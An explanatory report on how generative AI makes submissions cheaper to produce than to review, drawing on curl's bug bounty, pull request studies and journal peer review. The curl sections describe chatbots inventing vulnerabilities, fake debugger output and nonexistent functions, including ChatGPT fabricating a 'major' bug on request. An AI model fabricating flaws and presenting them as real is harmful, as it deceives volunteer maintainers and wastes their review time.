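# When AI makes contributions cheaper to produce than to review: open source, bug bounties and peer review

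## Why cheap submissions overload reviewers

Open source projects, bug bounty programmes and academic journals all depend on work that strangers send them. Open source projects let anyone read, reuse and propose changes to their code. Bug bounty programmes pay people who report real security flaws. Journals, and in some fields conferences, publish research papers. In all three settings, an expert has to spend hours reading what arrives to decide whether to accept it.

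Writing a submission used to take hours, often many more than reading it. Generative AI has cut that to minutes or less, while a person still needs about as long as before to judge the result. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, wrote in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." This gap between the effort of producing a submission and the effort of judging it is the review burden asymmetry. From 2022 onwards, it brought reviewers a stream of false or worthless submissions and later, as AI systems improved, more correct ones than they could handle.

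### From sender to decision

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The contributor edits a copy of the code and asks the project to adopt the edit. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains that anyone who can read the code may comment on the proposal, and that each reviewer ends a review by choosing to comment, approve or request changes. Administrators can require approvals before anyone merges the change into the project's code. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* adds that contributors cannot approve their own pull requests, and that an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does not count towards the requirement.

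Maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers, decide which changes to accept. They have to work out whether a change is correct, useful, maintainable and worth carrying forward (Robles and German, 2026, *You can contribute if you*). Carrying it forward takes the longest, because the contributor may collect the credit and leave, and the maintainer then looks after the new code for years.

A vulnerability report claims that a program has a flaw an attacker could use. People usually send these reports privately so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a fix exists. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, is unusually open about how it handles them. Its lead developer described the process in September 2025 in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The reporter filed the claim through HackerOne, a website for such reports,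 and one of the seven members of curl's security team replied, on average within an hour. Several members then examined the claim, asked questions and tried to reproduce the flaw, which took from hours to several days. Most reports ended there because they described no security problem. For the few real flaws, the team agreed on a severity with the reporter, wrote a patch and an advisory, assigned the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and published everything with the next release.

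At that point the reporter could claim a reward from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. The fund paid for flaws, but nobody paid for the hours spent reviewing reports that described no flaw. curl's current policy offers no rewards and asks reporters to file low- or medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help with them.

Those hours add up because several people work on each report. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each one took up three or four members of the team, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave a similar range of two to eight hours and called the time "unbudgeted, unallocated".

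An editor first decides whether to reject a paper at once (a desk rejection) or ask other researchers in the field to review it. The reviewers read the paper, write a report and usually recommend a verdict, and the editor makes the decision. An author whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal, where new reviewers assess it from scratch. Reviewers are traditionally unpaid. Bergstrom and Gross (2025) point out in *Will anyone review this paper?* that a journal short of reviewers therefore can't raise wages the way an employer short of workers can. Editors in many fields were already sending more invitations for each reviewer who accepted.

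Researchers who submit papers may also review other people's, so authors as a group share the work of peer review. But the work of reviewing any one paper falls on people other than its author, as it does with open source contributions and bug reports. *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, a 2026 paper, accordingly treats reviewers' time as a finite shared resource.

### What one valid submission costs

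Suppose a review takes r hours and a share p of submissions is valid, meaning they are what they claim to be. Reviewers then have to read 1/p submissions on average to find a valid one, which takes r/p hours.

If r is three hours and 15% of submissions are valid, reviewers spend 20 hours for each valid submission. If the valid rate drops to 5%, they spend 60, though each review still takes three hours. Stenberg put curl's valid rate for 2025 below 5%, as Axios reported. A project that receives 40 submissions a month spends 120 hours reviewing them at either rate, but at 5% it gets two valid ones instead of six.

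If the valid rate stays at 15% and the volume doubles, the project receives 80 submissions, of which 12 are valid. Reviewers still spend 20 hours for each valid submission they find, but their total review time rises from 120 hours a month to 240, and a handful of volunteers may not have another 120 hours to give. The project could learn of twice as many flaws or get twice as many usable changes, but only if someone reads the submissions.

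A falling valid rate and a flood of correct work call for different remedies. A filter that catches false submissions helps a great deal with the first but rather little with the second, because correct work passes the filter. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, reach a similar result in a mathematical model of journals. In their model, flawed papers and valid but insignificant papers arrive in separate streams, and validity checks stop only the flawed ones. Sorting papers by significance becomes more valuable, relative to checking their validity, as the ratio of insignificant papers to flawed ones rises, subject to some adjustments. An editor would therefore need to know which stream is growing before buying any tool.

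The formula also uses a single review time, r, for every submission, although an obvious fabrication may take minutes to dismiss and a subtle, correct report may take days. If a valid submission takes six hours to judge and an invalid one takes one hour, the review time per valid submission is 6 + (1 − p)/p hours, which is about 12 hours at a valid rate of 15% and 25 hours at 5%. It still rises as the valid rate falls, but less steeply than with a single r. Differences in review time also limit the relief when the valid rate recovers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk given that October, that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. If the valid rate rises from 5% back to 15% while the average review lengthens from three hours to six, the review time per valid report falls from 60 hours to 40, instead of returning to 20.

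### Nine cents to produce, 36 dollars to judge

Stenberg's slides also quote a cost example from *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a May 2026 article by David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, which sells security tools. Lindner's team told Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, to run basic security checks on a business application of 1.8 million lines of code. Seven hours later the team had 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Using the model cost $315.

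Lindner calculated the cost of review by assuming that a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour, and that triage takes 30 minutes per finding. Triage is the first sorting of submissions into those to reject, pass on or study closely. Here it meant reading the finding, following the code and making a judgement. On those assumptions, triaging 3,560 findings takes 1,780 hours, most of a working year, and costs about $128,000. Each finding cost roughly 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to judge, about 400 times as much.

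Some of the assumptions behind the ratio favor the argument. The half hour is an estimate, which Lindner calls conservative, and nobody timed engineers on all 3,560 findings. The calculation also assumes that an engineer triages every finding, though Lindner concedes that many are not worth it. Triaging only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000, which is still over a hundred times the fee. The $315 leaves out the pay of whoever set up the scan. Contrast Security also has a commercial interest, since it promotes the kind of tools the article ends by recommending, which watch software while it runs. The article says that the vast majority of findings in the large scan were noise but gives no overall valid rate, so readers can't work out from it what one confirmed vulnerability cost.

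A second test ran three scans on an application of 50,000 lines. The basic scan returned 36 findings for $3, or about 8 cents each. A scan with a separate AI agent for each class of flaw returned 8 for $50, or about $6 each. Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, returned 19 for $236, or about $12 each. At the same $36 of triage per finding, reviewing a finding cost more than 400 times as much as producing it with the basic scan, about six times as much with the separate agents, and about three times as much with Claude Security. Both of the more expensive scans found the two clearest real flaws in the test, which the basic scan missed.

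So the asymmetry is partly a choice by the sender. Contrast Security estimated from a partial run that the careful scan of the large application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, and $65,000 to $150,000 once triage was included. The total is not very different from that of the cheap scan, but far more of it falls on whoever runs the scan. Inside one company that hardly matters, since the same budget pays for both. When the person running the scan is a stranger and the reader is a volunteer, the stranger saves tens of thousands of dollars by choosing the cheap scan, and the volunteer inherits the work. (Whether checking is harder than producing in general is another matter; here a machine did one job and a person the other.)

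### Why delay grows suddenly

Review capacity is the number of submissions that a group of reviewers can judge in a given time. As submissions increase toward that limit, delays stay short for a long while and then rise sharply.

The simplest model of a waiting line, the M/M/1 queue, shows why reviewers become overloaded. TU Eindhoven's *The M/M/1 system* lists its assumptions. Submissions arrive at random moments, independently of one another (a Poisson process). Review times are also random and follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. A single reviewer takes submissions in order of arrival, and no submission leaves the line unreviewed, however long the line gets. On average, submissions arrive more slowly than the reviewer can judge them.

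Under these assumptions, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals), as MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives. For a reviewer who can judge ten submissions a week, the mean time is as follows.

| Arrivals per week | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of submissions on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
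| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |
| More than 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

In every row, the review takes a tenth of a week on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Increasing arrivals from five to nine a week adds less than a week to the delay. Increasing them from nine to 9.9, only 10% more, multiplies the delay by ten. Past ten a week, the delay has no stable average. At twelve a week, the backlog grows by about two submissions every week and passes 100 within a year.

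Delays build up because submissions arrive in random bursts and some reviews take longer than usual. A reviewer with spare time can clear a burst in the next quiet spell, but one who is busy 99% of the time has almost no quiet spells and can't recover the hours spent idle when the queue was empty. In this model, about 5% of submissions take more than three times the average time, which is more than three weeks at nine arrivals a week.

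No security team or journal works quite like this. Teams have several members, take urgent matters first, and work extra evenings when the pile grows. The ten-week figure is a long-run average that would take many months to reach. But the shape of the curve carries over to real queues. It explains how a project that has coped for years can be overwhelmed by what looks like a modest increase, and some recent increases have been large. A popular open source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, by Robinson's estimate in Axios, and some now get hundreds at one time. At two to eight hours each, a batch of 100 would occupy one full-time person for five to twenty weeks.

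Reviewers can also respond to overload by reading faster, which the model leaves out. This raises capacity but lowers accuracy. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) notes that reviewers under time pressure can miss defects, especially since generated code tends to look right on the surface. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models journals and conferences on the assumption that verdicts become noisier as each reviewer's load rises, and supports this with estimates from nine years of submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. An overloaded venue may therefore have no backlog but make worse decisions.

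### Effort as a filter

The number of submissions depends on how many people think making one is worthwhile, and until recently the work involved put many people off. Robles and German write that before AI, many attempted contributions never became submissions, because finishing one took time and some knowledge of the project. A submission was therefore evidence that someone had made an effort, and even if the code was weak, its author might be worth teaching.

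Economists and biologists study this as signalling theory. In the economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 account, an employer who cannot see ability directly may still infer it from something hard to acquire, such as education, provided that able people can acquire it more easily. *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to journals. In its model, a scientist can try a high-ranking journal first and fall back on a lower-ranking one. Trying the high-ranking journal is worthwhile when P × (B − b) > C, where P is the chance of acceptance there, B − b is the extra value of the better publication, and C is the cost of submitting.

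A made-up example shows how the filter works. Publishing in the better journal is worth 100 units more, and the journal accepts half of the strong papers it receives and a tenth of the weak ones. The expected gain from submitting is therefore 50 units for a strong paper and 10 for a weak one. If submitting takes time and effort worth 20 units, scientists send only the strong papers, and the journal never has to read the weak ones. They send everything if the time and effort fall to 2 units, and nothing if they rise to 60.

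Submission costs can also filter out weak papers by being higher for them, since it may take more effort to make weak research look compelling. Generative AI plausibly weakens the filter in three ways. It reduces the effort for everyone, narrows the difference in effort between strong and weak work, and, by polishing weak papers, can bring their chance of acceptance closer to that of strong ones. If the two chances become equal, as Tiokhin and colleagues point out, no submission cost can separate the papers.

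The best measurements of this effect come from a labour market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal along with a price. They scored how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before AI writing tools spread, scoring one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, and a good fit predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and fit no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, applicants had put less effort into the better-tailored ones.

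In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and employer replies on an online labour platform fell by 52% after an AI letter-writing tool became available. Employers turned to applicants' work histories, which may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics an employer could observe, including reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. When they simulated a market with no written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

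Unlike a cover letter, which is only a sign of what a worker can do, a code change is the work itself, and a maintainer can run and test it. Losing the signal of a contributor's skill therefore need not lead maintainers to accept bad code, but it does force them to examine every submission to find out whether it is good.

The effort once needed to contribute had serious faults as a filter. In the days of mailing lists, a newcomer had to subscribe, learn the customs, format a patch correctly and argue for it. GitHub concedes that this kept people out and never guaranteed quality. Projects spent years deliberately lowering the barrier, first with the pull request and then with labels that point beginners to easy tasks. Noise also got through, and maintainers were receiving waves of reports from automated scanners long before generative AI. Mozilla and GNOME, two large open source organisations,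 built formal triage systems because most incoming bug reports needed filtering.

In science, the filter of fees and effort favoured well-funded laboratories, which can pay submission fees and hand the formatting to junior members. Tiokhin and colleagues therefore expect such laboratories to send more weak work to top journals than a lone scientist would. The filter also favoured people who wrote well. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers more highly after a language editor had revised them, although clearer writing may also have made the contribution easier to see. AI tools give that help to people who could not afford an editor, and they help newcomers find their way around unfamiliar code. Restoring the old barriers would remove those gains.

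Losing the filter can also set off a feedback loop. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, authors submit to a top journal when their chance of acceptance exceeds the cost of submitting divided by the reward. If the reward is five times the cost, they submit when that chance is above 20%, and halving the cost lowers the threshold to 10%. With more papers to review, editors have to rely more on their best reviewers or use less suitable ones, so reviews become less accurate. This improves the odds for weak papers, so still more authors submit. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this would continue until everyone submits everything, but the feedback amplifies any initial increase.

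For bug bounties, the reward matters most. Projects offered money because finding flaws was slow, skilled work that few people would do for free. Once AI can write a plausible report in minutes, submitting one is worthwhile even if the chance of payment is very small.

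## False vulnerability reports and the end of curl's bounty, 2022 to January 2026

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the moderators of Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions and volunteers look after the quality. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes the moderators as saying that the answers were often wrong, but "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. Users had posted thousands of them, and recognizing a bad one often took a careful reader with some expertise. The moderators wrote that this had "effectively swamped" their volunteers, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.

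Stack Overflow's ban let moderators punish anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even for an otherwise acceptable answer, so they didn't have to check whether the answer was right. The site loses little if a good answer disappears, because someone else can write another. But if a security team rejects a report because it sounds like a chatbot wrote it, the team may miss a real flaw that attackers could find before anyone fixes it. The curl team therefore kept reading AI-written reports when they began to arrive.

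### The bounty before and after chatbots

curl opened its bounty in April 2019. Stenberg (2020), in *curl's bug bounty one year in*, counted 112 reports in the first year, of which six described real vulnerabilities. That is a valid rate of 5%, about as low as the rate that later helped to end the programme, and it came years before ChatGPT. The team coped because roughly 80% of the reports concerned things that the rules plainly excluded, and members could dismiss them quickly. Many people reported, for example, that anyone could edit the project's wiki. curl paid out only $1,400 that year, and Stenberg planned to raise the rewards because no "tsunami" of reports had come.

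The reports then got better. By January 2024, curl had received 415 reports, confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and paid more than $70,000, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. Another 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar. After the first year, 58 of 303 reports were valid, or 19%.

As a rough estimate, about 14 of the 86 reports curl received in 2024 identified real vulnerabilities. By mid-July 2025 the count of confirmed vulnerabilities had reached 81, which is 17 more than at the start of 2024. Reports were arriving at about two a week in 2025 and about 5% of them were valid, so only about three of the 17 can date from that year. Stenberg (2026) gives the totals of 86 reports for 2024 and 181 for 2025 in the 2 January issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

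| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5% |
| April 2020 to December 2023 | 303 | 58 | 19% |
| 2024 | 86 | About 14 (estimate) | About 16% |
| 2025 | 181 | At most 9 | Below 5% |

The rows add up to the 87 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed through the bounty when it closed, which earned reporters more than $100,000 in rewards. Although AI-written false reports had been arriving since 2023, the share of reports that were valid held up through 2024 and fell sharply only in 2025. That year the team read twice as many reports as the year before and probably found fewer flaws.

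Stenberg's estimates imply a range of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, so 181 reports would take about 270 to 2,200 hours, or at least 30 hours for each real flaw. The 2,200-hour figure assumes that every report took 12 hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but in *Death by a thousand slops* he pointed out that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so a single false report could use up all their curl time for the week.

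### Early warnings

The first AI-written report on Stenberg's list of bad examples dates from the autumn of 2023. The day before curl was due to disclose a serious vulnerability, a user wrongly reported that the details had already leaked online. The user said that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had found the problem, but Bard had mixed facts about older flaws. Because the user named the tool, the team closed the report without much work.

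The next false report took longer to dismiss. On the morning of 28 December 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold. The report was neat and detailed, and the user proposed a fix. Stenberg acknowledged it and, nineteen minutes later, had read the code three times without finding the fault. He asked exactly where it was, received several invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a chatbot had written the replies but could not be sure.

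Stenberg described both cases in a blog post in January 2024 and summed up the general problem as "Better crap is worse". The team had always received careless reports, he wrote, but could discard them as easily as the most stupid spam. A false report that looks competent takes longer to discard, and because security comes before other work, it takes a developer away from fixing real bugs. He also refused to reject reports just because they showed signs of AI writing, since someone who writes poor English may have found a real flaw and used a chatbot to describe it.

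Seth Larson of the Python project gave a similar warning in December 2024. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes him as saying that the new reports looked "potentially legitimate and thus require time to refute", and he advised maintainers to treat them as if they were malicious. In *Slop security reports for open source*, Larson (2024) blamed faulty scanner results and reporters who had not thought critically about what they were sending, as well as chatbots.

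### A crash that never happened

On 4 May 2025, a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a report about HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. An HTTP/3 connection carries many streams of data at once. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. According to the report, this loop would corrupt curl's memory and crash it, and might let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

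evilginx supplied code for the malicious server, commands to start it, and a session in gdb, a debugger, which is a program for pausing other programs and inspecting their memory. In the session, curl stops with a memory error inside a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. One of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values it is working on, contains 0x4141414141414141. In the usual encoding of text, 41 stands for the letter A, and the malicious server sends long runs of that letter. A security specialist would take the value as a sign that the attacker's data had spilled into a place where it did not belong. evilginx even added a rule that network monitoring software could use to detect the attack.

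All of it was false, as Stenberg (2026) told the audience at FOSDEM, a large open source conference, in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*. The function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. In hindsight, there were two small signs of this. The crash appears under the words "Expected Output", and the patch for the server software bears the version identifiers 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, whereas real ones are computed from file contents and look random. But an honest reporter might also tidy up the details of a real flaw, so neither sign proved that the report was false.

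It isn't publicly known how long evilginx took, but another sender's mistake in December 2024 suggests how little work is needed. That person filed at least twelve reports against widely used projects on GitHub and accidentally pasted a conversation with ChatGPT into some of them. According to *Daniel's week* of 13 December (Stenberg, 2024), the user asked for the major bug in a piece of code, and ChatGPT invented one. The user then asked for a bug report that made it sound extremely major, and submitted the result.

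Disproving a report like the one about HTTP/3 takes much longer:

1. The reader searches curl's code for the function and finds nothing within seconds. But the name begins with ngtcp2, which is a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so the reader has to search there as well. Harry Sintonen, who analysed the report in public, wrote that when someone questions a missing function, the sender points to older or newer versions and cites code revisions that do not exist. Each of those is another thing to look up.
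2. The reader tries to run the attack. This means installing the server software and applying evilginx's patch, which Sintonen described as a patch to imaginary code. When the patch fails, the reader has to rule out a mistake of their own or a wrong version of the software.
3. If the reader gets a server running and curl does not crash, they have learned only that it does not crash on this machine. Memory errors can depend on how someone compiled the program and on what else is in memory.
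4. The reader studies the code that handles such messages, because curl might still mishandle a loop even if evilginx got every detail wrong. A single input that crashes the program proves a flaw. Ruling one out means following every path that the data could take, and only someone who knows the code well can do that with confidence.
5. The reader asks the sender to explain. The sender can paste the question into a chatbot and return a long, apologetic answer with a slightly different claim, and the reader goes back to the first step.

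Stenberg estimates that curl runs in up to 30 billion installations, so wrongly dismissing a real flaw could do great harm. That is a reason to continue past the first step, although stopping there would have been right for this report. At FOSDEM, he admitted that he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and "wasted far too much time" on this one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

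A reproducer, a small program or set of steps that makes a reported fault happen on demand, would have saved most of that work because a reader can run it. The report from evilginx included something that looked like a reproducer, but someone had to try to repair it before the team could learn that it did not work.

### What curl tried

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable. The penalty matters to people who have built up a record on the site, but a newcomer loses nothing by abandoning an account and opening another.

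In December 2024, Stenberg added a demand to curl's HackerOne page that reporters disclose any use of AI, and predicted that it would have no effect. Two days after the HTTP/3 report, the software developer Simon Willison republished Stenberg's announcement of stricter rules. Every reporter now had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report, and those who had could expect follow-up questions testing whether they understood what they had reported. curl would also immediately ban anyone who sent AI slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed", Stenberg wrote in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), comparing the reports to an attack that floods a server with traffic until it stops working.

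Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. curl had no way to check their answers, and reporters who said yes got only extra questions and suspicion. Follow-up questions also failed to expose reporters who didn't understand their own reports, because they could give the questions to a chatbot. Stenberg's slides call the human in these exchanges "just a copy-and-paste proxy". Each round took the sender seconds and gave the team another long reply to check.

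Bans had the same problem as reputation, since a banned user could return under a new name the next day, and new senders kept appearing. Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, grew from 21 entries in mid-July 2025 to 36 by late November, with instant bans in force throughout.

Public ridicule worked somewhat better, by Stenberg's account, but did not end the reports. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, curl warned reporters that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" if they wasted the team's time. This can't deter a sender who has never heard of curl's complaints, and one who uses a throwaway alias has little to lose. Ridicule may also have done the most harm to people who least deserved it. In January 2026 one person told Stenberg that the mockery had ruined their professional life. In *Daniel's week* of 16 January, Stenberg (2026) thought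 this was an exaggeration and defended the practice, but conceded that such a person might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

By then the length of reports had become a burden too. In December 2025, Stenberg added a sentence to the submission page asking people to be brief and not to let an AI pad their case with hundreds of lines. Later that month he received a 736-line report that he complained could have been 20 lines (Stenberg 2025, *Daniel's week*, 27 December).

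Many people suggested charging a fee to submit a report, but the team never tried it. In theory, a refundable fee could work well. Suppose a sender gets the fee F back, plus a reward R, if the report is valid, and loses the fee otherwise. If the report has a probability p of being valid, submitting it is profitable on average only when p × R exceeds (1 − p) × F. curl's average reward was about $1,150. At that reward, a $12 fee would make submitting a losing bet for someone who sends unchecked chatbot output with a 1% chance of being valid. A skilled researcher with a 50% chance would still expect to gain more than $560.

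Stenberg thought charging a fee would be hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it. The calculation also works only if senders know their chances. Many seemed to believe they had found a flaw, and someone who is 90% sure they are right will readily pay $12.

### The closure

Stenberg had raised the idea of dropping the rewards in July 2025, but the team agreed to wait and see. Reports rose from about two a week in the first half of the year to three or four a week by September, and Christmas may have been the most intense period. In the second week of January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, and working through them took a good while, but none turned out to be a vulnerability. They brought the year's total to twenty reports in sixteen days.

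In the same email, Stenberg announced the plan to close the bounty, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) confirmed that it would stop on 31 January. The stated aim was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". According to the notice that replaced the bounty's rules, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

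The strain on maintainers was part of the reason, along with the hours. Axios quotes Stenberg as writing of a "serious mental toll" and of reports "hampering our will to live". In his slides, he also lists the danger to curl's users that a team worn down by false reports may reject a true one.

Paid rewards had also drawn skilled researchers to curl, and Stenberg had recognised in July that some of them would leave if the bounty closed. He hoped people would keep reporting real vulnerabilities without payment.

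### How much of it was AI

curl's own figures do not show that AI caused the whole decline. In July 2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop and about 5% as valid. The remaining 75% were neither. If curl had been able to delete every report that it recognised as AI slop, the valid rate would have risen only from 5% to about 6%.

He called some of the rest "human slop" and said that it was also increasing. His slides include examples of people who reported finding curl's code repository, which is public, or reported that curl can read local files when a user gives it a file address, as it is designed to do. In other cases, people passed on something a scanner had flagged.

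Nobody can count AI slop reliably. Stenberg suspected that AI had produced many of the reports he attributed to humans. By February 2026 he estimated that slop made up 30% to 70% of submissions, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. If 5% of all reports are valid and 30% are AI slop, then 7% of the others are valid. If 70% are AI slop, the figure is 17%, close to curl's usual rate before 2025. His estimates are therefore consistent with AI explaining anywhere from rather little to nearly all of the decline in the share of valid reports.

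Stenberg put much of the blame on money. curl had offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and he said this was why every report was labelled critical. Sintonen suspected that evilginx had collected rewards from other organisations that found it cheaper to pay than to have an expert check the report. If so, curl could not remove the incentive alone, because a sender who profits from other projects loses little by trying curl as well. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter who uses AI himself, supported closing the bounty, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

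Money was not the whole explanation either. At FOSDEM, a member of the audience said that their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen such reports increase by 600%. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested that ending curl's bounty "may not make much difference", though four days were too few to tell. (curl had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, soon announced a return to HackerOne, still without rewards.)

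Meanwhile, AI tools were also helping to find real problems in curl. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help. By the time of his FOSDEM talk nine months later, it had fixed more than a hundred problems found with AI tools, including some from the security companies ZeroPath and Aisle Research. Earlier methods had missed these problems, though most must have been ordinary bugs, since curl confirmed at most nine vulnerabilities through the bounty in 2025. The tools found places where a comment contradicted the code beside it, where curl departed from a protocol's specification, and where it made wrong assumptions about what another library would return. Conventional code analysers can't find errors of the last kind because they examine only the project's own code.

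These findings also needed review, and Stenberg warned that the tools "easily lead to issue overload". He thought the results depended on whether a capable person had used a good tool and checked its output. The person who sent the HTTP/3 report had left that checking to curl's maintainers.

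## How large the flood of AI-written pull requests was, 2025 to 2026

curl could count its vulnerability reports because they came through one channel and the team gave each of them a verdict. Nobody has such a count for AI-written pull requests. Contributors send them to many thousands of projects, usually without mentioning AI, and a busy maintainer may close one without a word. Two research teams have tried to measure them anyway. One compared the pull requests that arrived in 2025 with a forecast based on earlier years, and concluded that AI had put open source as a whole under strain. The other searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, and found them in fewer than one project in a hundred.

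### Pull requests in 2025 against a forecast

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues opened in 294 repositories from January 2023 to December 2025. A repository holds a project's code and its history, and an issue is an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. The researchers chose the repositories from a directory of projects that welcome beginners, and kept only active ones with at least 5,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. They excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots, but AI agents working through people's accounts stayed in the data.

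To find out what AI had changed, the team needed an estimate of what 2025 would have looked like without it. Its method, a Bayesian structural time series, forecasts a series of numbers from the series' own past. For the number of pull requests, it works roughly like this:

1. Add up the pull requests that people opened each week in 2023 and 2024.
2. Treat each week's total as an underlying level, which can drift slowly, plus random noise. Estimate from the two years where the level stood at the end of 2024 and how much the totals usually vary.
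3. Carry the level forward through 2025 many times over, with random variation each time. The average of these runs is the forecast, and their spread shows how far the real totals might stray from it by chance.
4. Subtract the forecast from the real totals. The team counted a difference as an effect if the model gave at least a 95% probability that it was not chance.

The team did the same for the share of pull requests that maintainers merged, the number of issues and the share of issues completed. It also made separate forecasts for one-time contributors, who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue, and recurring contributors, who sent more. The 2025 results differed from the forecasts as follows.

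| | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | +6.8% | +6.9% | +5.8% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |
| Issues opened | −8.1% | −12.4% | +4.0% (could be chance) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

The increase is about 520 pull requests a week, or 27,000 over the year. Spread evenly, that is fewer than two extra per repository per week.

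The merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower, in relative terms, than forecast. Judging by the rounded figures in the paper, maintainers merged about 41% of these pull requests, compared with a forecast of about 50%. But one-time contributors opened only about one in twenty pull requests. Their extra submissions and lower merge rate together left about 50 more unmerged pull requests a week across the 294 repositories combined, or one per repository every five or six weeks.

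Recurring contributors opened about 96% of the extra pull requests. Some may be strangers who repeatedly send AI-written changes, but the group also includes maintainers and employees of the companies behind many projects. Kibana, a data-display tool made by the software company Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the extra 520 for the whole sample, although the two figures have different baselines. A company whose programmers write more code with AI also has more to review, but it can tell them to slow down.

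All of this assumes that 2025 would otherwise have continued from 2023 and 2024. Researchers normally test such an assumption on a comparison group that the change did not reach, but Afroz and colleagues had none because AI tools were available to everyone. Their estimate therefore includes the effects of whatever else changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth. According to the title of GitHub's annual report for 2025, which Afroz and colleagues cite, a new developer was joining every second, a rate of more than 31 million a year. Some of those people would have sent pull requests even without AI.

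January 2025 is also a somewhat arbitrary date for the break. The team chose it because complaints on blogs, on Reddit and on a mailing list for open source mentors became frequent that year, and because a more exact date would have implied false precision. Developers already used AI in 2023 and 2024, so the baseline contains some AI-written work, which would make the estimated effect too small. If the model assumed a constant baseline, as the paper's description suggests, ordinary growth could make the estimate too large.

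Afroz and colleagues checked this by pretending that the break had come in January 2024 and looking for effects in that year. They found none for pull requests, which supports the main result, though a forecast from a single year of data is imprecise enough to miss a moderate change. They did find effects for issues, so something had been changing before 2025, and they treat their issue figures with more caution. Recent issues have also had less time to be completed than those from 2023, which by itself would lower the completed share towards the end of the period.

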